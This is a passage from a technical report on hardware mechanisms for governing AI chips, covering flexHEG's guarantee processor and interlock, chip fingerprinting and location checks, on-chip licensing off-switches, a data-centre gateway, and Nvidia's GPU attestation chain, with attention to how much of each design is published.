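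Open firmware would let chip owners read the code to see what the software does, which attestation cannot show with a signed hash. In the interim report, Petrie and colleagues said that owners could compile the firmware themselves from public source code. They could then compare the resulting hash with the one that the governments had signed. This works only if the same source code always compiles to the same file, which engineers have to arrange deliberately. The group also ruled out "phoning home", meaning that the device would never send information out without the owner's permission and review. In a talk about flexHEG, the first requirement that davidad (the name Dalrymple usually goes by) listed was that the device be trustworthy to its owner.

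The AI chip itself could stay closed. Chip makers compete on speed and guard the designs that produce it. According to Petrie and Aarne, a guarantee processor can be smaller, simpler and less dependent on speed, so it could be open-sourced without revealing trade secrets. In Part I, Petrie and colleagues recommend extending an existing open-source root of trust, such as OpenTitan or Caliptra. They also want companies to open existing components, such as the processor that manages Nvidia's GPUs, but they describe this as the more ambitious option.

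The interlock similarly reduces how much secret information the chip maker would have to share. Because it controls everything that enters and leaves the AI chip, engineers have less need to understand or trust what happens inside. They could also adapt the system to new chips more quickly.

It is less clear that the guarantee processor can stay small. Petrie and Aarne would like it to be powerful enough to recheck the work of one of the 192 main computing units on an Nvidia Blackwell chip. Even on the older H100, 1/192 of the chip's capacity is about ten trillion operations a second, far more than a security processor like OpenTitan can manage. They accept that a less powerful processor might work. A faster one would be harder to audit, and more of its design might be commercially valuable.

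Some secrecy remains in the plans. In the interim report, Petrie and colleagues suggest that it might help security to "obfuscate the information collection system", which is hard to reconcile with a fully open design. Part II has a similar problem with software that would try to recognise forbidden work from its general patterns. Like Shavit's secret heuristics, such software works better if developers don't know the details. Petrie and Aarne admit that it would be hard to keep such details from a state, and that some agreements would depend on everything being open.

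The group's proposal for secret safety tests is easier to reconcile with openness. An evaluator could hide its test questions from the developer, and the developer could hide its model from the evaluator, while both could inspect the program that ran the test. Only the questions and the model would be secret, much as Kerckhoffs's principle allows a secret key in a public system.

In practice, openness might also come late. In Part I, Petrie and colleagues sketch a path that begins with commercial security features and fairly simple physical protection, possibly in closed products. Experts from the other side would get the design documents and source code, and go through each design decision, only after major governments decided to coordinate. The parties to an agreement could then audit the device, but it would not be fully open until the end of the process.

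### Checking chips against the published design

The group proposes checking whether a factory has followed the published design by comparing the design with physical scans of randomly chosen chips, the kind of check Bellemare described. Aarne and Petrie suggest that someone other than the manufacturer would test every guarantee processor, and that about one finished device in a thousand would be tested much more extensively. Inspectors would take detailed images of some or all of the devices in this sample.

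The calculation is the same as for Shavit's inspections. If someone has compromised 1,000 devices and inspectors sample one device in a thousand, the chance of sampling at least one compromised device is about 63%. If the inspectors imaged only a tenth of the sample, the chance of imaging at least one would fall to about 10%. Sampling is therefore more useful against large-scale cheating. Aarne and Petrie point out that a single compromised device might be enough to steal a powerful model, and a sample would almost certainly miss it.

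The inspectors would also need a reliable way to compare the image with the design. Engineers describe a chip's logic in a special programming language, and software turns that description into a physical layout, so an inspector has to work backwards from the layout to the code. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025), which Kulp and Heim co-wrote, lists this comparison as an open research problem, along with the development of thoroughly checked open-source designs for security features. Both parts of the flexHEG group's proposal, the open design and the scan, therefore needed further research.

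Even a perfect match to the published design would not rule out a flaw in that design. Aarne and Petrie mention speculation that the US National Security Agency planted subtle weaknesses in two American encryption standards, DES and Dual_EC_DRBG. Both standards were public, but being able to read them did not settle whether they had been weakened. Aarne and Petrie think that governments that distrust each other may have to design some components together and justify every choice to each other. They consider this especially important for the enclosure, because physical protection is a less established science than cryptography and harder to verify mathematically.

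If governments could not work together even that closely, each bloc could supply its own guarantee processor, and the device would lock unless the processors agreed. Each bloc would then need to trust only its own processor, but both would still need to trust the enclosure, perhaps one casing inside another. Aarne and Petrie give an example in which this duplication raises the cost of the security measures from 5% to 10% of the cost of the AI chip.

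They would also publish the procedures for overseeing the factories and pay people who found weaknesses in them. A footnote addresses the objection that physical security is better kept obscure. The reply is that the most important potential attackers are the participating governments, which would know how the oversight worked anyway, so publication would mainly help independent experts check it. This argument is good when the parties to a treaty are the main threat, but weaker for smugglers or criminal groups, which would not otherwise have the information.

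### Counting operations across a cluster

The most detailed example in Part II is a method for counting the floating-point operations, or basic arithmetic steps, behind a result that many chips produced together. Regulators use this number as a rough measure of what an AI model can do. A single running total would count some operations twice because chips pass results back and forth. Suppose chip A performs 2,000 operations and sends its result to chip B. Chip B performs another 1,000 and returns its own result, with a note that it took 3,000 operations in all. If A adds this to its own 2,000, it gets 5,000, but the two chips have performed only 3,000.

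Petrie and Aarne avoid the double counting by keeping a separate log entry for each chip. At the start, the operator switches every chip off and on to clear its memory. Each interlock then creates a new session identifier for its chip and sets the count to zero. Whenever a chip sends data to another, its interlock attaches the entire log. The receiving interlock adds any chips missing from its own log and keeps the higher count for any chip that both logs list.

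| Event | Log at chip A | Log at chip B |
|---|---|---|
| A performs 2,000 operations | A: 2,000 | B: 0 |
| A sends its result to B | A: 2,000 | A: 2,000; B: 0 |
| B performs 1,000 operations | A: 2,000 | A: 2,000; B: 1,000 |
| B sends its result to A | A: 2,000; B: 1,000 | A: 2,000; B: 1,000 |

Both logs now add up to 3,000. The total includes every operation that could have influenced the data, whether or not it did, so it works as the upper limit a developer needs to prove that a model stayed below a threshold. However, the method misses some work, such as failed attempts whose results a chip never sends on.

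The log is fairly small. An identifier takes 16 bytes and a count takes 12, enough for numbers up to about 8 × 10<sup>28</sup>. Data from outside the cluster gets an entry with a 32-byte hash. At roughly 30 bytes per entry, a log of one million sources takes about 30 megabytes.

Outside data needs an entry because it could contain the results of computation that nobody counted. Petrie and Aarne suggest that an auditor could confirm where the data came from, or that the system could accept only data that had existed for some time. In their example, the limit is 10<sup>26</sup> operations and the data must be three months old, so a developer who chained separate runs to reach 10<sup>27</sup> operations would need at least 30 months.

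The published protocol explains how to combine operation counts from a million chips, but it assumes that each interlock already has a trustworthy count for its own chip and leaves open how to get one. Petrie and Aarne say the interlock could get the count from the chip's performance counters, the code the chip runs or its power use. But the counters are inside the supposed black box, and power use gives only an approximate count. Ansari also warns that manufacturers designed today's performance counters for debugging, not to resist tampering.

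The size of the log could also matter more than Petrie and Aarne suggest. They compare its 30 megabytes with the gigabytes that chips typically exchange, but some messages are much smaller. The log would be thirty times the size of a one-megabyte message and would take 0.3 milliseconds to send at 100 gigabytes a second. They mention that some devices could summarise the counts for a group of chips but don't explain how the summaries would avoid double counting.

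An engineer implementing the protocol would still have to choose a message format and decide what happens when a message is lost or a chip fails during a run. The engineer would also have to set a rule for comparing operations at different levels of numerical precision and a limit on the error in each chip's count. Petrie and Aarne provide no code for the protocol and report no tests of it. Their description falls between an architecture and a specification on the scale of disclosure. It is detailed enough for critics to find weaknesses, but two companies working from it would probably build incompatible devices.

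### What the authors could not find out

Petrie and Aarne relied on public information and acknowledged its gaps. They could not tell how well enclosures like those of the top-rated security modules would withstand a government, because so little had been published about those modules. In the interim report, Petrie and colleagues had called it unclear whether a state could defeat the best enclosures. Eight months later, Petrie and Aarne thought a state probably could, but they found it difficult to estimate the cost per device. Rohlf's criticism of the early proposals depends on that cost.

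Petrie and Aarne mention rumours of private US government projects with more advanced protection, and suggest that governments with classified information might be better placed to judge whether a highly secure enclosure is feasible. If the rumours are true, the public literature understates what is possible. Classified evidence would not help much with a treaty, though, because a government could not easily convince a rival without showing it.

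Details about commercial chips were missing too. Nvidia had suggested that its Blackwell chips might be able to encrypt NVLink traffic, but Petrie and Aarne found no public details. Nvidia does not publish its design schedules either, so their estimate that major changes take about three years came from other sources. They described the small processors already on AI chips as especially promising for running the checks, but the designs are generally proprietary, so outsiders would need the manufacturer's help to reprogram them, and auditors would find it harder to confirm what the new firmware did.

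### The open-source processor as a future project

Part II includes a plan for a research programme costing between $10 million and $100 million, with four main projects.

| Project | Main result | Estimated work |
|---|---|---|
| Secure enclosure | A tamper-evident design, with evidence that it is secure | 2–10 person-years |
| Guarantee processor | A review of existing processors | 2–4 person-years |
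| | An open-source processor design | 10–40 person-years |
| Record of computations | A language for describing AI workloads, with ways to check the descriptions | About 24 person-years |
| Rule checking | Software that decides whether a workload complies | At least 14 person-years |

Together these come to about 50 to 90 person-years, possibly more, before anyone combines the results into a working system. The programme planned to produce the open-source processor, and the 2025 reports did not include design files for it. Petrie and Aarne intended it as a block of circuitry that manufacturers could build into their own products. They wanted specialists to manufacture it, test it and try to break it before anyone relied on it.

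The plan calls for an open-source design only for the processor. For the enclosure, it calls for recommendations and evidence of security, but not a published design. It is therefore unclear how much the public would learn about the enclosure, the part of the system manufacturers are most secretive about.

The flexHEG reports set a tight schedule, with devices ready for large-scale use by 2027, in time for the large data centres that companies were planning. They estimated that AI chips with built-in flexHEG hardware would take between 3.7 and 7.9 years to replace the older chips used for the most advanced AI. They therefore favoured parts that others could add to existing servers. These parts might be ready in two to four years if the engineering went smoothly.

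By April 2025 the group had a prototype that measured a chip's power use, but not a complete device. A year later, Ansari still listed flexHEG's method of counting operations among the mechanisms that need more research and development.

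## Later designs, prototypes and released code, 2024 to 2026

While the flexHEG group planned a complete system, other researchers and a few start-ups worked on smaller parts of the problem. By late 2026 their results included two downloadable programs, a set of physical tests and several detailed designs. There were also reports of working prototypes, but no code or plans for them seem to be public.

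### What a stranger can download

The most complete release is a program that distinguishes individual AI chips by small manufacturing differences. Tee and Happel (2026) described how it works in *GPU Fingerprinting for Location Verification* and put the full code and their measurements on GitHub. The other release comes from the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with the risks of advanced AI, and the start-up Mithril Security. The code has an Apache 2.0 licence, so anyone can change and reuse it. The software is a proof of concept for Intel processors, not AI chips, and is not ready for deployment.

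Other projects published less. *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* (Petrie, 2025) proposes an off-switch made of thousands of small circuits on each chip, but links to no chip design files. In *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors*, Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues (2026) specified a device that records all the traffic entering and leaving a data centre, but they had tested it only in simulation. *Thwarting Key Extraction and Supply Chain attacks by Detonating GPUs*, a 2025 talk at BSides Las Vegas, reported physical tests of a way to destroy a chip when someone tampers with it.

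| Project and makers | Date | Licence | What is public | Hardware | What is missing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chip fingerprinting (Tee and Happel) | May 2026 | None named in the paper | Full code and measurements | Nvidia H200 | A location test, large trials, security testing |
| Proof of concept for AI governance (Future of Life Institute, Mithril Security) | Not established | Apache 2.0 | Code that builds on Mithril's BlindAI software | Intel processors with SGX | Support for AI chips, a deployable version |
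| Location check (makers not named) | By September 2026 | No release found | Reports that it works | Nvidia H100 | Code, accuracy figures |
| FlexHEG power meter (makers not named) | By April 2025 | No release found | A mention in the flexHEG reports | AI chips | Plans, code, test results |
| Record of training software (EQTY Lab) | By April 2025 | Not established | A white paper | Processors and AI chips with confidential computing | Not established |
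| Offline licensing in firmware (Petrie) | 2024 | No release found | A paper | Security hardware on existing chips | Firmware |
| Embedded off-switch (Petrie) | September 2025 | No release found | A paper | Future AI chips | Chip design files, tests |
| Data-centre gateway (Cankaya and colleagues) | April 2026 | No release found | A design specification | Network equipment | A hardware demonstration |
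| Tamper response (BSides Las Vegas talk) | August 2025 | No design files found | Set-up and results of eight tests | Nvidia P100 | A tamper sensor, a certified safe casing |
| Tamper-detecting enclosure (TamperSec) | In development | No release found | A general description | AI servers and chips | Design, sensor details, test results |

"No release found" does not mean anyone decided to keep the work secret. Petrie and Aarne, for example, mention the power meter twice without naming its makers or linking to any plans. The makers may have thought it too rough to share. None of the papers behind these projects gives a reason for holding back code.

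The clearer cases of withholding are commercial products not designed for AI governance, such as the IBM and Private Machines modules, whose makers probably withhold details to keep the designs obscure. Petrie and Aarne also describe the Intel Management Engine, a small processor inside many Intel chips, as closed-source and obfuscated. Intel uses it for theft prevention and for licences that unlock features, which makes it a close commercial counterpart to the guarantee processor.

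### Location checks

In April 2024, the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS) published *Location Verification for AI Chips*, in which Brass and Aarne compared ways of locating chips and concluded that measuring signal delay looked most promising. They meant the paper as an introduction, so it made the policy case and outlined an architecture.

The method relies on the fact that a signal cannot travel faster than light. If a chip's answer reaches a server *t* seconds after the server sends a request, the chip is at most *ct*/2 away, where *c* is the speed of light. An answer after 10 milliseconds puts the chip within 1,500 kilometres. Light travels about a third more slowly in optical fibre, so the realistic limit is closer to 1,000 kilometres. Repeating the measurement from several servers narrows down the area where the chip could be.

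Avellar and Grunewald (2026), in *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports*, suggest that the US government could have this working in about a year. They repeat Brass and Aarne's cost estimates of less than $1 million to develop the firmware and $2.5 million to $12.5 million a year to run the servers. The method works only once a chip is installed and connected, so it would not help while chips are in transit or in a warehouse.

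Avellar and Grunewald also report that someone built a rudimentary version for Nvidia's H100. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund, which campaigns for AI safety laws, wrote that working prototypes existed on H100 chips, in reply to technology trade associations that had called the method untested. Published code and accuracy figures would have been a much better reply, because the associations' engineers could have repeated the test.

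Outsiders can build a prototype but could not deploy it on their own. Avellar and Grunewald assign the firmware update, the secret keys and the server network to chip manufacturers. Nvidia was already developing its own location software.

### Identifying a chip without a stored key

A location check also has to establish which chip responded. Existing proposals rely on a secret key inside the chip. Tee and Happel wanted an alternative because Nvidia's confidential computing system is not designed to withstand advanced physical attacks. Their program instead relies on the manufacturing differences that make each chip unique.

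An Nvidia GPU contains many processing units, called streaming multiprocessors, that work in parallel. The program makes them all access a shared counter at once. Each unit reads the current number and adds one, so the number it reads shows its place in the order. Tiny physical differences affect the order, and over many rounds the results form a pattern characteristic of the chip. Hohentanner and colleagues had published the basic method in 2025. Tee and Happel reduced the noise and added a seed, a number that determines which thread (a single stream of instructions) accesses the counter in each unit and how long it waits.

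Before a chip is sold, its maker would run the program with many random seeds and record the resulting fingerprints. Later, a server would send the chip one of those seeds, compare the new fingerprint with the recorded one and measure how long the chip takes to respond. The server would use each seed only once, so a stored answer would not work.

For the test, Tee and Happel rented 24 H200 chips from a cloud provider and ran the program ten times on each chip with each of two seeds, for a total of 480 runs. They used eight of every ten runs as the recorded set and tried to identify the chip from the other two. They compared fingerprints by adding up the differences between corresponding numbers, then picked the closest match.

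| Method | Correct identifications | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| One run | 98.8% | 97.3% to 99.5% |
| Better match of two runs | 100% | 98.5% to 100% |

Guessing would have been right about 4% of the time. In a separate test on eight chips and 16 seeds, different seeds produced clearly different fingerprints, as the scheme requires.

These are good results for a small sample, but a regulator would have to distinguish hundreds of thousands of chips. Tee and Happel expect that to require more fingerprints per chip. They also want to know whether a fingerprint survives transport, temperature changes and years of use.

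The tests measured identification but not location, and combining the two could be difficult. One run takes about 2.9 seconds. A signal in fibre travels 100 kilometres and back in about a millisecond, so if the run time varied by 1%, or 29 milliseconds, the distance estimate would be uncertain by 2,900 kilometres. Tee and Happel recognise that the run time has to be consistent, but they don't report how much it varied.

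Anyone with access to H200 chips can download the code and repeat the experiment, so the project is at the source level of disclosure. The code may not be open source in the strict sense, because the paper does not name a licence permitting reuse.

Because Nvidia keeps details of the chip's internals secret, Tee and Happel could not predict what would work and developed the program by trial and error. They think knowing those details would greatly help in testing the chip's security.

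However, they suggest developing many fingerprinting programs and keeping some unpublished and in reserve, so that a cheat could never be sure which one the server would send next. Part of the protection would then depend on secrecy, as with Shavit's secret heuristics.

### Records of how a developer trained a model

Location checks don't show what a chip is doing. The Future of Life Institute and Mithril Security wanted to prove that a model came from running particular code on a particular dataset, or that training had gone through the data a certain number of times. Their software uses Intel's SGX, which sets aside a protected area of an ordinary processor. Developers can use the software to study how such a proof works, but proving anything about a large training run would require the same protection on thousands of AI chips.

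EQTY Lab's design includes the AI chip. As Petrie and Aarne describe it, hardware keys in the main processor and the GPU sign a record of the software on the machine at the start. The hardware keys also sign a temporary key, which then signs all the code and data the developer loads for training. An auditor who receives the complete logs can check them against the signatures.

This gives good evidence of what the protected machine ran, but the auditor has to see the code and data. Petrie and Aarne suggest automating the check, as in flexHEG, so that the logs could stay private. Even then, the developer could train another model with ordinary software that keeps no record. Petrie and Aarne consider the approach more suitable for domestic regulation than for a treaty between rivals, because a company would find it hard to hide a major effort to defeat the system.

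It is unclear whether EQTY Lab has released its code, and the same is true of Lucid Computing, another start-up in this field.

### Offline licences and an off-switch in the chip

Petrie first proposed a firmware version of offline licensing in 2024. It would use security hardware that AI chips already contain, which made it the quickest kind of off-switch to deploy. Outside researchers could write the licensing code, but they could not offer a finished product because these chips run only firmware that the manufacturer has signed.

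The 2025 design is for future chips. Petrie was concerned that firmware licensing depends on a few components, any of which could be a single point of failure. The new design spreads the licence check over as many as 10,000 separate security blocks, each of which controls a small but essential operation, such as an addition or the routing of data. Each block works as follows:

1. When the chip starts, the block's usage allowance is zero and its part of the chip does not work.
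2. The block generates a random number, which the chip's owner passes on to whoever issues licences.
3. The issuer signs a licence for that number with a private key and returns it.
4. The block checks the signature against a public key in its circuitry and increases the allowance.
5. Every operation reduces the allowance by one, and the block stops working when none is left.

The chip switches itself off unless someone keeps renewing its licences. Petrie chose this design because an "off" signal cannot reliably reach a chip that is offline and in an unknown place.

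The blocks would take up little space. The signature circuit needs about 9,000 logic gates, or close to 40,000 transistors, so 10,000 blocks would use 400 million transistors, 0.5% of the 80 billion on an H100. The random numbers are 128 bits long, and Petrie estimates a chance of about 10<sup>−25</sup> that a new one matches any earlier licence, assuming 36 trillion earlier licences. The inputs listed for that total (a million chips with 1,000 blocks each, and two licences a day for five years) give about 3.7 trillion, and 36 trillion would require 10,000 blocks per chip. The chance is negligible with either total.

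The number of blocks matters more for communication. Petrie estimates that a chip would have to send out about 10 kilobytes of random numbers to renew its licences, and acknowledges that this could worry operators of data centres that are cut off from the internet. At 16 bytes per number, 1,000 blocks would send 16 kilobytes and 10,000 blocks would send 160 kilobytes. The larger design would give operators more reason to worry that confidential data could leave with the random numbers.

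The design partly answers Rohlf's demand that an attacker's costs should rise with the number of chips. To unlock a chip physically, an attacker would have to defeat most of its blocks without damaging the surrounding circuits, then repeat the work on the next chip. A design flaw common to all the blocks would remove this advantage, so Petrie recommends mixing blocks designed by different teams, including some that use other kinds of cryptography and some that use none.

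The main version of the design can also be published without revealing a secret, because the chip stores only a public key. This fits Kerckhoffs's principle well, since the only secret is the issuer's private key, which is kept elsewhere. Petrie recommends small, auditable blocks but does not ask in the paper for them to be open source. Petrie also says that outsiders' trust would depend on a detailed investigation of the design, the factory and the handling of keys.

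The paper gives the steps, component sizes and random-number length, which brings it close to the specification level. An engineer would still have to define the licence format, decide which operations to control and write the circuit description. The paper reports no test results, although 9,000 gates would fit on a small FPGA, so a single block could be tested without a chip factory. To put thousands of blocks into a commercial AI chip, its designer would have to cooperate. Petrie warns that faulty blocks could stop legitimate customers from using their chips.

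### Two surveys and their place on the scale

Two broader publications cover many of these mechanisms, but neither adds a design that anyone could build. One is the 2025 report by O'Gara and colleagues, which came out of an August 2024 workshop of researchers in hardware security, machine learning and policy. Its chapters on verifying training and use, verifying which chips are connected, location checks and offline licensing each describe the technical idea, possible attacks and open research questions. The report then covers the components that the mechanisms share, such as secure memory, clocks, meters and counters that only go up.

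The report describes its designs at the architecture level. It gives slightly more detail on its licensing scheme, but no data formats, code or test results. O'Gara and colleagues thought such research should give governments and AI developers tools they could choose whether to use. They wanted the work to start early because changes to chips take years to reach the market.

The taxonomy of 20 mechanisms that Ansari published in April 2026 sits between the policy case and the architecture level. It describes and compares other people's designs, and its main contribution is a readiness rating for each:

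| Rating | Meaning |
|---|---|
| Currently deployable | Working prototypes or products exist |
| Near-term | Needs engineering but no basic research |
| Requires R&D | Plausible, but no working prototype |
| Speculative | No clear way to build it |

Several of the monitoring methods with the top rating need no new hardware. Cloud companies already keep billing records that show how many chips a customer used and for how long. Software that analyses power use and network traffic has recognised AI training with 95% accuracy across ten types of model, though only where nobody was trying to disguise the training. By contrast, Ansari rates on-chip counting of operations as requiring R&D, and cites an earlier assessment that found no working prototypes.

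That matches what is available to download. The two software releases, like the H100 location check, use features of processors that people can already buy, and no design files are public for the mechanisms that need new circuits.

Ansari also compares the off-switch with flexHEG. The off-switch's thousands of blocks provide redundancy, but they are spread across the chip with no single barrier around them. FlexHEG's single guarantee processor is easier to enclose, but the whole system depends on it. The comparison is useful, although the off-switch only controls whether a chip may run, while the guarantee processor is also supposed to check what it runs.

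Ansari writes that almost all of the literature on these mechanisms comes from policy researchers, lawyers and political scientists who do not engage with the technology in detail. This is a fair description of many early proposals, but it is too harsh on O'Gara and colleagues, who include several academic specialists in hardware security, and on Petrie's circuit-level work.

### A gateway that needs no jointly trusted processor

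The flexHEG group wanted the design of its guarantee processor to be open because governments that distrust each other would have to agree on it. Cankaya and colleagues tried to remove the need for such a processor. Their gateway would sit on every connection between a data centre and the outside world, further from the AI chip than most hardware-enabled mechanisms.

The gateway first replaces optional parts of each outgoing message's header with random or fixed values and sends the messages on a regular schedule. It then hashes the contents and sends only the hashes to the inspectors, while the data centre's operator keeps the data. If the inspectors later ask about a particular hash, the operator must supply the matching data to a protected facility, which can repeat the computation and check it against the rules.

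Both sides can watch the equipment without touching it. Passive optical splitters, which divide a beam of light in two, give the operator a copy of everything sent to the inspectors, so the operator can confirm that only correct hashes leave the building. Each side commits to a number before seeing the other's, and the gateway combines the two to generate the random values. Neither side can control the result as long as it cannot change its number after committing.

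This changes what has to be public. Each side could use a processor that the other has never inspected, as long as both know the rules for what it should send out and can check that it follows them. Cankaya and colleagues say that transparent designs would add further protection but that their own design does not depend on transparency. *There is no need for mutually trusted chips*, a working draft on the forum LessWrong, puts the same idea more bluntly in its title. Its author posted it partly so that experts would point out mistakes.

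The evidence that the gateway would work is still limited. The Python simulation handled about 39 megabits a second, while a typical data-centre link carries 100 gigabits a second, over 2,500 times as much. Cankaya and colleagues say other engineers have already built similar traffic-cleaning equipment for 100-gigabit links, which makes the speed look achievable. They expect that a small team could build a demonstration device in a few months.

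It is harder to limit how much information could still leave the cluster unnoticed. For 200,000 chips at full capacity, they calculate a worst case of about 40 megabits a second, enough to send out a one-terabyte model in less than three days. They hope to reduce this by making AI computations exactly repeatable. The scheme also assumes that inspectors have ruled out every other connection to the building.

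The paper calls itself an "actionable design specification" and gives the order of operations, storage needs and memory per connection. It belongs at the specification level, though a builder would have to settle many details. Publishing the estimate of the remaining leak was useful because other researchers can use it to see which part of the design needs the most work.

### Enclosures and tamper response

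No one seems to have published design files or test results for a complete flexHEG enclosure or guarantee processor by late 2026. The start-up TamperSec was working on the enclosure. Its job advertisement, posted on LessWrong by jonathan h, describes a casing meant to prevent even nanometre-scale changes to an AI chip. The company was looking for engineers to design and prototype the hardware, and someone to develop the business.

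Happel, who co-wrote the fingerprinting paper, works at TamperSec. The company's public record therefore includes full code for a research project but only a general description of its main product. A start-up has commercial reasons to keep a product design private, and a maker of tamper sensors also has security reasons. TamperSec does not appear to have said publicly whether either applies.

The most detailed physical results come from the BSides Las Vegas talk, which presented its work as a possible part of flexHEG. Its author argued that erasing the keys is not always enough and that destroying the chip gives a stronger guarantee. Of eight tests, four destroyed the chip, one knocked it loose, and three left it intact or had no clear effect. The author called the method reliable, which overstates these results, although he or she was trying different arrangements and the last one worked.

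The tests covered only the response to tampering and did not include a sensor to detect it. A real product would also need permits and a casing that could safely contain the damage. The talk described the set-up and the failures, which manufacturers of secure hardware rarely disclose. On the five-level scale, the talk reached the final level for one component, while the rest of the system remained an idea.

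### Open-source security chips

A team that wanted to build a guarantee processor could start from existing open-source designs. OpenTitan, which Google and the British non-profit lowRISC announced in 2019, is a design for a root of trust. AMD, Google, Microsoft and Nvidia introduced Caliptra in 2022 as a block that manufacturers can build into data-centre chips. Both projects publish their chip designs and firmware under the Apache 2.0 licence.

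Both were made for ordinary computer security, not AI governance. They help a device check its firmware as it starts, protect its keys and prove its identity. The flexHEG group recommended them as a base because a guarantee processor needs the same functions.

A guarantee processor's other functions, such as checking workloads and handling updates signed by several parties, go beyond those of a root of trust. Petrie and Aarne also want it to have enough memory for months of logs. The designers of OpenTitan and Caliptra had no reason to provide for any of this.

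The open files would spare a team much of the work on secure start-up and cryptography, and give auditors a design that other engineers had already examined. But the team could not connect the result to the data path of a commercial AI chip without help from the manufacturer, whose firmware and interfaces may be closed.

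## What Nvidia discloses about its attestation system

Nvidia designs most of the chips that these projects would govern, and its data-centre GPUs already support attestation. The company introduced the feature for AI workloads with the H100, its first Hopper GPU, as part of confidential computing. Confidential computing runs a workload in a hardware-protected area that the machine's operator cannot read. Before sending data to a GPU rented from a cloud company, a bank can use attestation to check that the chip is genuine and runs approved firmware. A regulator could use the same check to find out whether a chip runs firmware that enforces a licence.

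*Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge* (Gu, Valdez and colleagues, 2025) explains that this protection also depends on a feature of the main processor, either Intel's TDX or AMD's SEV, that encrypts the memory of a virtual machine (a simulated computer that shares its hardware with others). The program that checks the GPU usually runs inside this confidential virtual machine. Nvidia assumes that whoever runs the host computer may be hostile and may try to replace the GPU's firmware or intercept its traffic. Its design does not protect against sophisticated physical attacks, such as opening the chip's package to probe the connections inside, which an owner trying to evade export controls might attempt.

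### The fused key and signed firmware

During manufacture, each GPU receives a unique secret key, stored permanently in microscopic fuses. Nvidia also issues a certificate that links the matching public key to that GPU. Anyone who can use the GPU can read the certificate, but outsiders can't observe the manufacturing process, so they have to trust Nvidia and its manufacturing partners to have generated the key properly and kept no copy.

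When the GPU starts, several small processors inside it check and load firmware in turn. The Foundation Security Processor (FSP) starts first, from code built permanently into the chip. The GPU System Processor (GSP) manages the GPU and communicates with the driver, the software through which the host computer uses the GPU. A third processor, SEC2, handles much of the security work. Some servers also have a separate Microchip controller that checks the FSP's firmware. An answer in the developer-forum thread *Are the On-Die Root of Trust and SEC2 security microcontroller...* gives the order in which these parts start. Gu and colleagues attribute the answer to an Nvidia engineer.

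The GSP's firmware loads as follows:

1. The driver places two firmware files in the computer's ordinary memory.
2. It sends the FSP the address of the first file, with a hash, a public key and a signature.
3. The FSP copies the file, checks the signature and allows the code to run.
4. That code loads the second, main file into the GPU's memory and checks it too.
5. The GSP starts running the main file and agrees encryption keys with the driver.

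Outsiders know this sequence in detail because the driver takes part in it and Nvidia publishes the driver's source code. The Linux kernel documentation page *FSP (Foundation Security Processor) and Secure Boot* now also outlines the process for Hopper and its successor, Blackwell. The firmware files come with the driver, so anyone can download them, but only as machine code, because Nvidia has not published the firmware's source code. The signature proves that Nvidia approved a file, but users have to trust that Nvidia did not approve one with a back door or a serious mistake.

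### Five certificates and 64 records

The GPU combines its fused secret with measurements of its firmware to produce an attestation key, so a change to that firmware produces a different key. It signs its attestation report with the attestation key and uses the fused key to sign a certificate for the attestation key.

The checking program, or verifier, needs five certificates to trace the attestation key back to Nvidia. The GPU supplies two, for the attestation key and the device itself. The driver supplies the other three, for the Nvidia authority that certified the device, the GPU model and Nvidia's root authority. A compromised driver could supply a false root certificate, so the verifier replaces that one with its own copy. It then checks with an Nvidia service whether the company has revoked any of the certificates. A programmer can write all these checks from public information, but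 every certificate depends on Nvidia's root key.

Next, the verifier sends the GPU a nonce, a random number used only once, and asks for a report. The GPU includes the nonce in the report so that nobody can pass off an old report as a new one. The report has 64 measurement records, each with a size, a 48-byte hash and a code for the measurement format, as well as a block of data that identifies the driver and firmware versions.

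Nvidia sorts the GPU's measurements into six broad categories: fixed hardware settings, firmware, hardware state after start-up, settings that can change while the GPU runs, low-level code loaded by the driver, and "signed opaque data", which it describes only as proprietary data structures used in attestation. The general message format follows a published industry standard, the Security Protocol and Data Model (SPDM). The firmware that takes the measurements is closed-source, so the verifier has to trust it to measure the right things and report them correctly.

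Public sources differ on which processor produces the attestation report. Gu and colleagues found that Nvidia named the FSP in a 2023 talk but SEC2 in its patents. They think the difference doesn't affect security, because both processors are inside the part of the chip that users must trust anyway. That is true for a customer who trusts the whole chip, but an auditor would still need to know which processor's firmware to read.

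### Reference measurements and the final result

The verifier checks the hashes in the report against expected values, called reference measurements, which Nvidia publishes in signed files. One file covers the driver version and another covers the VBIOS, the start-up firmware stored with the GPU. Nvidia generates the values when it builds each version. A wiki page of the IETF, an internet standards body, shows how anyone can list the available files. Nvidia's *Reference Integrity Measurements (RIM) Guide* gives commands for downloading them with a key from a developer account.

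Each entry in a file has an index number and one or more permitted hashes. The measurements pass only if, at every active index, the GPU reports a hash permitted for that index. The verifier also confirms that the two files do not both have an active entry for the same index.

The current version of the attestation result, described in Nvidia's *GPU Claims*, has 31 items for each GPU, including whether the signatures were valid, whether the nonce matched, and whether the chip's debugging functions were off. A further item gives the overall result as true or false. According to Nvidia, after a pass, the user or the user's management software must still set the GPU to "ready" before it is available. The security company CENSUS tested the system on Google's cloud and found, in *Challenging the Boundaries of Confidential Computing for AI* (2025), that the attestation report does not record this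 ready state.

Users can run the comparison on their own machine or send the report to Nvidia's Remote Attestation Service. Intel has a service that checks the main processor and the GPU together, but it forwards the GPU's part to Nvidia (Intel, 2026). If Nvidia's service is down, Intel's service returns an error. Intel also offers a local verifier, which avoids this request to Nvidia but still needs Nvidia's reference measurements and revocation data. Another company, Confident Security, wrote an open-source library for collecting attestation data from Nvidia hardware. According to *Open-Sourcing go-nvtrust a Go Library for NVIDIA GPU and NVSwitch Confidential Computing Attestation*, the library also relies on Nvidia's service for verification.

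Outsiders can therefore replace the checking program, but they still depend on Nvidia for the device key, the firmware, the expected hashes and the revocation data. Nvidia's attestation service also collects users' IP addresses and the unique identities of their GPUs. Nvidia says it deletes this data when it no longer needs it to run, secure or repair the service. A government that checked a rival's chips through the service could reveal to an American company which chips it was inspecting and when.

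Nvidia describes attestation as independent confirmation that systems are "authentic, unmodified, and operating as intended". A successful check shows that a system is authentic and unmodified, as long as Nvidia's keys are safe. It does not confirm that the system is operating as intended, because it does not show how the firmware behaves. "Independent" is also generous, since Nvidia makes the chip, signs the firmware and supplies the expected answers.

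### Measurements named only by number

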